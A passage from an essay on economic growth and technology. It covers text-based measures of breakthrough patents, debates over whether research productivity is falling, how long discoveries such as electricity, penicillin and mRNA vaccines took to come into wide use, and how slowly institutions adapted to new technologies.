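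This measure rose more steeply than any other in the record, and nearly all of the rise came from two steps, fission and then fusion, within about a decade.

People usually learn to control a technology from its accidents, but that works only while the accidents are small enough to survive. In March 1954 American designers, who were among the best-informed physicists in the world, expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield the equivalent of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It yielded 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would stay inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

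Nobody has tested a bomb larger than the one exploded in 1961, because military planners came to prefer accurate missiles to enormous warheads. But the world's stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. A society can therefore remain in danger for decades after a technology stops advancing.

### Counting breakthroughs

The most direct way to measure discovery is to count inventions. Patents are the obvious source, since American records go back to 1790, but most patents protect trivial improvements. Economists usually identify the important ones by counting how often later patents cite them. But the Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so by this measure Edison's era appears to have produced almost no important inventions.

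Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the words of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that resembled little before them and much after them:

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Kelly and colleagues counted two patents as similar if they shared distinctive words, and they judged how distinctive a word was only from patents granted before the earlier of the two. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, for example, was among the first to contain the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeated. If the researchers had judged distinctiveness from the whole collection, the phrase would have looked common, and Tesla would have received little credit for introducing it.

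Kelly and colleagues adjusted for differences between years, classed the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs, and counted them per head of population. They found three waves. The first, in 1870–1880, included the telephone and electric lighting, and the second, in 1920–1935, was largely chemicals and plastics. The third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications and was still under way when the data ended.

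Researchers tested the new measure on about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents on the new measure, compared with 54 per cent when ranked by citations. However, the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

The waves do not match the productivity record closely. The years from 1935 to 1985 fall between two peaks, yet they include much of the fastest American growth. Kelly and colleagues found that a higher count of breakthroughs predicts faster productivity growth over the following decade, so delay may explain part of the mismatch. The wave since 1985 is harder to explain this way, because productivity growth was weak for most of it.

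Some of that recent wave may come from changes in patenting habits. When software firms began to patent heavily, many similar patents followed the early software patents, whether or not the early ones had influenced anyone. But adjusting for differences between years would hide any period in which inventions were better overall.

Any count of inventions has other problems. Engerman and Wright note that patents are only one way to protect an invention and suit some industries better than others. Patents per head fell during much of the twentieth century, which they think probably reflects the rise of corporate laboratories with other means of protection rather than a decline in invention. Lists of famous inventions are biased because their compilers choose what is familiar today and recent inventions have had less time to become famous. A count also treats penicillin and a better zip fastener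 as equal unless someone weights them, and then the result depends on the weights.

### Did the decisive inventions come earlier?

Smil argues in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) that the decisive inventions clustered between 1867 and 1914. They included practical generators, electric light, power stations, the petrol engine, cheap aluminium, the telephone, radio and synthetic ammonia. Many inventions from the period, such as the steam turbine and the induction motor, still work on the same principles. In his account, technical progress in the twentieth century consisted mostly of improving these inventions and spreading them to billions of people.

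The evidence on health and food partly supports him, because germ theory and the ammonia process both date from his period. Gordon also places his "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century. But antibiotics, nuclear fission, the transistor and the structure of DNA all came after 1914, and Kelly and colleagues' count shows a separate peak in 1920–1935.

Dating inventions by the discoveries behind them would put the cluster earlier than Smil does, since Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind generators in 1831. Dating them by when they entered everyday life would put it later, since most American farms had no mains electricity until the 1940s.

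Smil's dating is most persuasive for the technologies behind the American boom of 1920–1970, which makes the boom a less reassuring precedent than it seems. In those years, families, firms and governments adjusted to cars and electric power, which engineers had understood for decades. If a discovery came into mass use within ten years, people would have to adjust to it without that earlier engineering knowledge.

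## Research effort and the rising cost of new ideas

American output per hour grew only slightly faster from 1970 to 2014 than from 1890 to 1920, although the country had far more researchers by then. Ekerdt and Wu's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024) estimates from census records and a survey of graduates that the number of American researchers grew more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

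US spending on research and development (R&D) also rose, from about 1.4 per cent of GDP in 1953 to about 3.4 per cent in 2021. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. The number of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 as part of the same expansion, though papers are a less precise measure of effort than years of work.

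If growth had risen in proportion to research effort, income per person in the United States would have been growing by more than 20 per cent a year by the end of the twentieth century. Economists have debated for three decades why it was not.

### The idea production function

Economists relate research effort to progress with an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

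A is the level of technology, usually measured by TFP. S is research effort, and c is a constant that converts effort into growth.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when research effort increases. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the growth rate. In practice researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories both pay to search for the same drug, and this lowers λ. If λ were 0.75, doubling effort would raise growth by 68 per cent.

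Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each further percentage gain becomes harder as technology advances. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes. Each time technology doubled, the growth from a given research effort would halve if β were 1 and fall to an eighth if β were 3.

Old ideas also help people find new ones. The transistor, for example, led to the computers scientists use. β reflects the balance between this help and the dwindling supply of easy problems. When β is between 0 and 1, the same research effort yields more new ideas each year, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. When β is above 1, the same effort yields fewer new ideas each year.

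Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which much of the later work builds on, in effect set β at 0. In the model, a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth forever, and more researchers would make it faster. Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen greatly while the growth rate had stayed flat, and proposed a model with β above 0.

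In Jones's version, growth stays steady only if effort keeps rising. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of technology is constant when these two cancel out:

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

Dividing both sides by β gives the steady rate:

steady growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

Ekerdt and Wu derive the same result in a 2026 appendix, with 1 − φ in place of β. If λ is 1, β is 3 and effort grows by 6 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If effort then stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

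Human research effort can't grow faster than the population for ever, because the share of people working in research must eventually stop rising. After that, effort grows only as fast as the workforce. If the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and λ is 1, technology grows by 0.33 per cent a year when β is 3 and by 2 per cent when β is 0.5. So whether human researchers alone could sustain the growth of the last century depends largely on β.

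### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

A fall in this ratio for the whole economy would not show that new ideas are getting harder to find, because firms make many more kinds of product than they used to. If they had spread the extra researchers across the extra products, the effort behind each one might not have changed. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies, where they could match the gains in each one to the researchers working on it.

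Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 41 per cent a year. They found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of improvement was roughly constant, research productivity must have fallen about 18-fold, or by nearly 7 per cent a year.

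Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat also rose fairly steadily from the 1960s, while research effort on them increased 3-fold to more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on how broadly relevant research is defined. Research productivity in seed yields fell by about 5 per cent a year.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved, and found that research productivity had fallen about fivefold since 1970. For cancer, they compared the number of clinical trials with gains in patients' survival. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity in cancer had risen between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find for a time.

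For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. Research effort rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate. In a passage that Timothy Taylor discusses in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), they say the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. It doubled its effort only about every 15 or 16 years, so growth slowed.

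If λ is 1, these aggregate figures imply a β of about 3.1, which means research productivity halves every time technology advances by 25 per cent. In 2020, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found research productivity falling there too, as the blog Nintil notes. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed the evidence and found the same pattern of rising effort across varied fields.

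The single-technology cases probably overstate the problem, because each follows one line of work for decades. Researchers who run out of easy gains in one field can move to a younger one. The economy-wide estimate allows for such moves and still shows a steep fall, but it depends on TFP, which reflects more than new technology.

### Percentages or absolute gains

Bloom and colleagues measure how much research effort a constant percentage gain requires. According to the OECD, the dispute over their result centres on whether this is the right measure. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that progress was getting harder by this standard but saw no reason to make it the benchmark.

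If a breeding programme added two bushels an acre to corn yields every year, the annual gain would have been nearly 8 per cent in the early 1930s, when yields were 26 bushels, and 1.5 per cent in 2000, when they were 137. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the programme's productivity would have fallen by four-fifths, although it still added the same two bushels an acre each year.

Chip researchers became 18 times less productive at doubling the number of transistors on a chip, even though they added vastly more transistors each time. A leading processor in the early 1970s had a couple of thousand transistors, so a doubling added a couple of thousand more. By the 2010s, a doubling added billions, so researchers became vastly more productive if productivity is measured by transistors added.

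Percentages are the better measure here, because people judge income growth by percentages and "a century in a decade" means ten times the usual percentage growth. But the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" suggests that researchers are producing less, which a fall in percentage growth per researcher does not show.

### Harder problems or weaker researchers

Ekerdt and Wu accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. If the most able people already worked in research in 1960, a sixfold expansion must have drawn in people less suited to it. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. Another version of the paper, which Noahpinion quotes, gives a range of 37 to 53 per cent.

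They infer ability from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal after 1960, as one would expect if less able people joined while the most able remained. They attribute the entry of less able people mainly to the growth of college attendance. Researchers became a smaller share of all graduates over the period.

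The method of Bloom and colleagues cannot detect a fall in researchers' average ability. Such a fall also lowers the average wage, so a given research budget appears to buy more researchers. After Ekerdt and Wu's correction, the sixfold rise in the number of researchers amounts to only about a threefold rise in effective effort.

Without this correction, Ekerdt and Wu's figures for 1960–2017 give a β of 1.8. With it, the model's predicted long-run growth rate is 1.85 times higher, equivalent to a β of about 1. The difference is half a percentage point of growth a year, which would double the ratio between the two predicted incomes every 138 years.

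The duplication that λ describes gets worse as the number of researchers rises, even if the population grows at the same rate. Researchers' average ability, however, falls only while research takes a growing share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional.

Pay is an imperfect guide to research ability, since employers also pay for management skill or for knowledge of a fashionable industry. Ekerdt and Wu's 2026 appendix also examines test scores and patent citations. Scientists and engineers from the 1997 cohort of a long-running American survey scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those from the 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores barely changed. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also attracted about 42 per cent fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for year, field and number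 of co-inventors.

Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the citation result. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, so equally able people may achieve less early in their careers. The result would then reflect ideas getting harder to find rather than weaker researchers.

### Counting patents instead of growth

Both of these accounts infer the number of new ideas from productivity growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to measure ideas separately. They linked American patents from 1977 to 2021 to confidential census records on nearly all private firms with employees, and examined how much R&D it took to produce a patent and how much growth followed from patents.

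In Fort and colleagues' data, R&D roughly tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. By Kelly and colleagues' text-based measure, the number of breakthrough patents rose similarly. Earlier economists had found falling patents per researcher, and Fort and colleagues found a similar fall in patents per dollar when they looked only at publicly listed companies, which hold a shrinking share of patents.

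Fort and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time and also found that increases in R&D came to yield proportionally more patents. A firm that raised its R&D by 10 per cent obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s.

Fort and colleagues also did not find that firms had become worse at using their ideas. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was at least as strong in the later years. Growth weakened, especially after 2002, in the part that a firm's own patents, size and age do not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from each other's ideas. Regulation and market structure could also hold back growth.

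Patents are a weak point in this argument. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 per cent by the 2010s. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the spread of software patenting. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, and it did not.

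The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the idea production function, new ideas per unit of effort rise with technology as long as β is below 1, even though the growth rate per unit of effort falls. Rising patents per dollar are therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 3.1. They are easy to reconcile with a β of 0.5, and roughly consistent with the value of about 1 that follows from Ekerdt and Wu's correction.

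Part of Bloom and colleagues' conclusion would still hold under the explanation Fort and colleagues suggest for the missing growth. If firms invent as well as ever but learn less from one another's inventions, society still gets less growth from a given research effort. In that case, helping ideas spread would raise growth more than adding researchers would.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

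In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had also become less disruptive. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1, according to how later authors cited them. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it made that work obsolete, and low if they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

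Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the data in 2024. A paper with no reference list in the database gets the highest possible score, because the database records no predecessors for later papers to cite. Missing reference lists are much more common among older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains after adjusting for the gaps.

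Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a paper and its predecessors. This would lower disruption scores even if research were as original as ever. The evidence that science has become less disruptive is therefore weaker than the evidence that growth per researcher has fallen.

### What a new source of effort could change

All sides in these disputes accept that the twentieth century's growth came with an enormous expansion of research. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, the United States needed that expansion just to keep growth from collapsing. Part of it cannot be repeated, because a country can make the shift to sending most of its young people to college only once. Ekerdt and Wu's results also suggest that the last people to join the research workforce added less than the first.

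If something other than people could do research, the limit set by population growth would no longer apply, so economists who think ideas are getting harder to find can also expect AI to accelerate growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding more and better researchers is all it takes to speed up growth. The group doubts this because of results from Fort and colleagues, one of whom, Nathan Goldschlag, works there.

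In this equation, a tenfold jump in research effort would raise growth tenfold at first if λ is 1, or about 5.6-fold if λ is 0.75. If effort then stayed at the new level, the boost would fade as technology advanced. Growth would fall by half once technology had improved by 25 per cent if β is 3.1, or once it had doubled if β is 1.

A lasting acceleration would therefore need research effort to keep growing much faster than it has in the past. American research effort took about half a century to grow tenfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that AI's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold every year, though how much research a given amount of computing can do is a separate question.

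## How long discoveries took to come into use

More research changes daily life only when people put its results to use. A discovery usually takes time to reach its first practical use and then more time to come into wide use, as the transistor did. Any measurable gain may come later still, because people may have to reorganise their work before a new tool makes them much more productive.

### Electric motors in American factories

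Engineers had a practical design for a dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, by 1867. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison was selling electricity within about fifteen years, and a year later motors were driving factory machines. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

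In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts saved some fuel but gained little else. Many owners saw no reason to scrap steam equipment that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until after 1914, when large power stations and regional networks brought the price down.

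The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new plant, and Bergeaud and colleagues add that architects and engineers needed years of practice to learn to design one.

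Electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, with faster growth in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright also found that the industries that electrified most got the most additional output from their capital. The productivity gain came some 40 years after the first factory motors, but almost as soon as most factories had them.

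Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, so electricity's apparent delay in raising productivity may have been partly due to the time the labour market took to change. Two wars and the Depression help to explain why a similar surge came so much later in Western Europe and Japan.

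Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later found that the companies that had reorganised around computers gained the most from them.

### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data spanning two centuries to estimate how long 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and medical scanners, took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

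Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew later. Use climbs steeply when a technology is new to a country and then flattens, so if the curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. They fitted the curve to American data first, because they trusted those most, and assumed that it had the same basic shape elsewhere. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to a patent of 1788, they estimated arrival in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

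In the 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn had enough data to apply the method to 1,278 pairs of country and technology. They set aside nearly a third because the results were impossible, such as a country adopting a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag was 47 years, but the median was 35, because a few old technologies took more than a century to reach many countries.

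Newer technologies have spread faster, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Part of this trend could be an artefact, because the data end in 2003 and leave out countries that had not adopted a technology by then. The longest lag they can include for something invented in 1983 is therefore 20 years. But the lag shortened at almost the same rate among technologies invented before 1950, for which this problem is much smaller, so most of the trend is probably real.

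### Arrival and depth of use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) measured adoption lag by the timing of a country's adoption curve and intensity of use by the curve's height. Across 25 technologies in 139 countries, the average lag was 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates, with depth of use in developing economies shown as a percentage of the level in advanced economies, after adjusting for income.

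| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Depth of use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The time discoveries took to come into use fell from over a century to a few years, but depth of use shows no such trend. The internet reached the average country about eight times as fast as electricity did, yet developing economies use it no more deeply, relative to rich ones, than they use electricity. Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones had a wider gap in depth of use between rich and developing economies.

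They see signs of a reversal in mobile networks, which poorer countries could build without laying telephone lines first. But their data for mobile networks, including the 135 per cent for 4G, count the people who live within reach of a signal, not how much anyone uses it.

Solar power is an exception to the trend toward shorter adoption lags. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the average country took 56 years to adopt it, longer than it took to adopt electricity. Solar cells first had to become cheap enough to compete with existing power stations. A newer technology can still spread slowly if it is expensive and an established alternative already works.

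### The 17 years from research to medical practice

Medical researchers often claim that new evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced the claim to a paper published in 2000 by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. They checked 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited the 2000 paper, and 77 repeated the 17-year figure.

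Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding up separate studies of different stages between original research and routine use. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, point out that one of the studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, which could raise the total to 23. Two other estimates also came to 17 years, but for different parts of the process. One measured how long research on newborn babies took to pass through four generations of citations. The other measured the time from a drug's discovery to its arrival on the market, where 17 years was the top of the range and the average was 12.

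Balas and Boren looked at nine clinical procedures and found that use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark study. At that rate, a procedure takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should get it. A more recent estimate, reported in *So what?*, covers five cancer-control measures, including mammography and vaccination against the virus that causes cervical cancer. These measures took 13 to 21 years to go from publication to implementation, with an average of 15. About 15 years is therefore a reasonable guess for a medical practice with good evidence behind it, but the time varies widely, and nobody has measured the full time from discovery to use for medicine in general.

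A shorter lag is not always better. Doctors gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

### How long trials take and how often they fail

Clinical trials account for much of the delay before a new drug comes into use. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average durations for 2011–2020 of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three phases, plus 1.3 years for regulators to decide, for a total of 10.5 years. However, one estimate for innovative drugs has a median of 8.3 years.

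Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, by Norstella, a company that sells data to drug makers, reports that 47 per cent of drugs passed phase I in 2014–2023, 28 per cent passed phase II and 55 per cent passed phase III. Regulators approved 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted. At these rates, of every 100 drugs that enter trials, 47 reach phase II, about 13 reach phase III and about 7 are approved.

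According to *Six decades of evidence*, between 80 and 91 per cent of drug candidates have failed since the 1960s, and about three-quarters of the reported failures had biological causes, such as a drug not working in people as it had in animals. Critics reply that some of those failures reflect how companies design trials and which risks they choose to take. Either way, the failure rate explains much of the delay, because a company that expects most candidates to fail will not pay for a large trial, let alone a factory, until the small trial has succeeded. AI that picked better candidates would raise the odds of success, but each candidate would still have to go through trials, which would take as long as before unless AI could shorten them too.

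### Penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish at St Mary's Hospital in London. Neither he nor the chemists who tried in the early 1930s could purify the unstable substance it produced, penicillin, in useful amounts, and most researchers lost interest. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying it at Oxford at the end of the decade. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the Oxford team treated a policeman with a severe infection, who improved at first but died after the supply ran out.

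Production was now the obstacle, so Florey went to the United States that summer to find help. Government scientists in Illinois fed the mould on a by-product of corn processing and searched for more productive strains, while companies learned to grow it in deep tanks. The government shared methods between competing firms and bought the output. American production rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945, when ordinary pharmacies began to sell the drug.

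Penicillin took 17 years to get from Fleming's discovery to pharmacies, no faster than the average for medicine, though that average is doubtful. But hardly anyone worked on it for about ten of those years, and it took five to get from tests in mice to pharmacies.

The COVID-19 vaccines came into use much faster. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 10 January 2020. The American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March, and two large phase III trials began on 27 July. On 2 December Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, less than 11 months after the sequence appeared. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written before any vaccine had been authorised, discussed whether 17 months might be possible.

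The 11 months spent developing the Covid-19 vaccine were the last step in about 30 years of research. In 1990 researchers showed that injecting mice with messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, made their muscles produce the corresponding protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found how to alter the molecule so that it provoked less inflammation. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

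Governments also took on the financial risk that usually makes companies work in sequence. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, started with a budget of about $10 billion and paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped phases of testing that they would normally run one after another. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived and put these vaccines ahead of other work. The epidemic sped up the trials because enough volunteers caught the disease within months to show whether the vaccines worked. In Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people, 162 of the first 170 cases were in the placebo group.

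Money and urgency cannot bring a discovery into use if the science isn't ready. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later there was still no effective vaccine. Nuclear fission, which went from discovery in 1938 to a bomb in 1945, had both a workable idea and a government willing to pay almost anything, as did penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines. Governments can give a few projects at a time that kind of support, but they could hardly give it to every promising result from a tenfold increase in research.

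Even the fastest vaccines, those for COVID-19, spread unevenly. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

### How quickly people took up generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2025. By comparison, about 20 per cent of adults used a computer three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and about 30 per cent were online three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

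The comparison favors AI because a computer in 1984 cost weeks of wages, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. ChatGPT spread quickly in part because computers and the internet had spread first. But any later product delivered as software will have the same advantage.

In the same survey, though, Americans spent only about 6 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, up from about 4 per cent nine months earlier. Hours are an imperfect gauge, since a worker can set an AI system a long task and leave it to run. But the gap between 55 and 6 per cent resembles what happened in the early factories that bought a motor and kept the shafts. People can open a chatbot in a minute, while a hospital or an insurer that wants the full benefit has to change who does which job, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes.

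### Does faster discovery mean faster change?

Most of the technologies in these records took decades to go from a first working version to wide use. That weakens the premise that faster discovery leads to faster change, but by less than it seems to. Suppose every invention took 40 years to spread, and the number of inventions per year rose tenfold. For most of those 40 years nothing unusual would happen, and then ten times as many technologies would come into wide use each year. A long lag gives a society notice of what is coming. It reduces the amount of change only if the new technologies compete for the same engineers, factories, trial volunteers or investment, so that some have to wait.

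Society has the least time to adapt when a new product runs on equipment that people already own, as generative AI does, or when a government pays for every stage at once, as with penicillin, the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines. The premise that discovery can outpace adaptation is therefore strongest for software and for technologies that governments want enough to fund in this way, including weapons. It is weakest for technologies that need new buildings or long trials, or that must replace equipment that still works. Those include most of the drugs, materials and energy systems that people hope AI will discover.

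## How fast societies adapted to twentieth-century technologies

A technology that takes decades to spread gives people time to prepare for it, but in the twentieth century they often did not use that time. American drivers began to buy leaded petrol in 1923, and the federal government did not limit its lead content until 50 years later. In the 1970s, however, biologists worked out safety rules for genetic engineering before anyone sold a product made with it.

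### Three ideas about falling behind

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material things, such as tools and factories, from the laws, customs and institutions people use to manage them. He argued that in modern times the material things usually change first, and people live with rules that no longer fit until the rest of culture catches up.

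His main example was industrial accidents. In an economy of farms and small workshops, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Railways and factories made accidents common, while courts gave employers new defences, such as the rule that they owed nothing if a fellow worker had caused the injury. Most American states replaced these lawsuits with automatic compensation between 1911 and 1920. Ogburn thought the change was needed by 1850–1870, so he put the lag at about half a century. Assuming one death a year per 1,000 workers, he estimated that accidents had killed 300,000 men in the 40 years after 1870. Germany had had such a scheme since 1884, so American lawmakers could not claim ignorance.

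To measure the lag, Ogburn had to decide when the reform became due, and people with different politics would choose different years. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective, though it revived briefly when atomic power arrived.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This dilemma of control does not depend on technology speeding up, since it would arise even in a society that adopted one new technology a century. Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct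 cheaply, keep several options open, and prefer many small installations to a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies.

The pacing problem, by contrast, is about speed. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argue in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. They also argue that lawmakers often write rules as if nothing will change. In 1990, for example, Congress tied a schedule of penalties for smog to the existing limit on ozone in the air, although regulators had to review that limit every five years. When regulators changed the limit in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

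Much of their evidence for acceleration consists of counts of patents, journals, transistors and data, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of laws needed to govern its use. Their examples of slow institutions are more persuasive than their claim that the gap between technology and institutions is growing exponentially.

### Three dates for each technology

Three dates for each technology make the lag easier to measure: when it came into wide use, when specialists presented officials or the public with a reasoned case that it did harm, and when the American government first imposed a major binding rule aimed at that harm. The time from the first date to the second shows how long people were ignorant of the harm, the time from the second to the third shows how long they took to act on what they knew, and Collingridge's dilemma involves both delays.

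The table applies this measure to seven technologies. Nuclear weapons and CFCs each have a second entry for the year governments signed the main treaty on them. Most dates of wide use are approximate, and the date for nuclear weapons is their first use in war.

| Technology | Wide use | Evidence of harm | Binding rule | Years from use to rule | Years from evidence to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
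| Nuclear weapons, control at home | 1945 | 1940 | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | 1 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons, spread abroad | 1945 | 1940 | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 | 28 |
| Cars, crash safety | 1925 | 1924 | 1966, vehicle safety act | 41 | 42 |
| Leaded petrol | 1935 | 1925 | 1973, limits on lead | 38 | 48 |
| DDT | 1945 | 1962 | 1972, ban on most uses | 27 | 10 |
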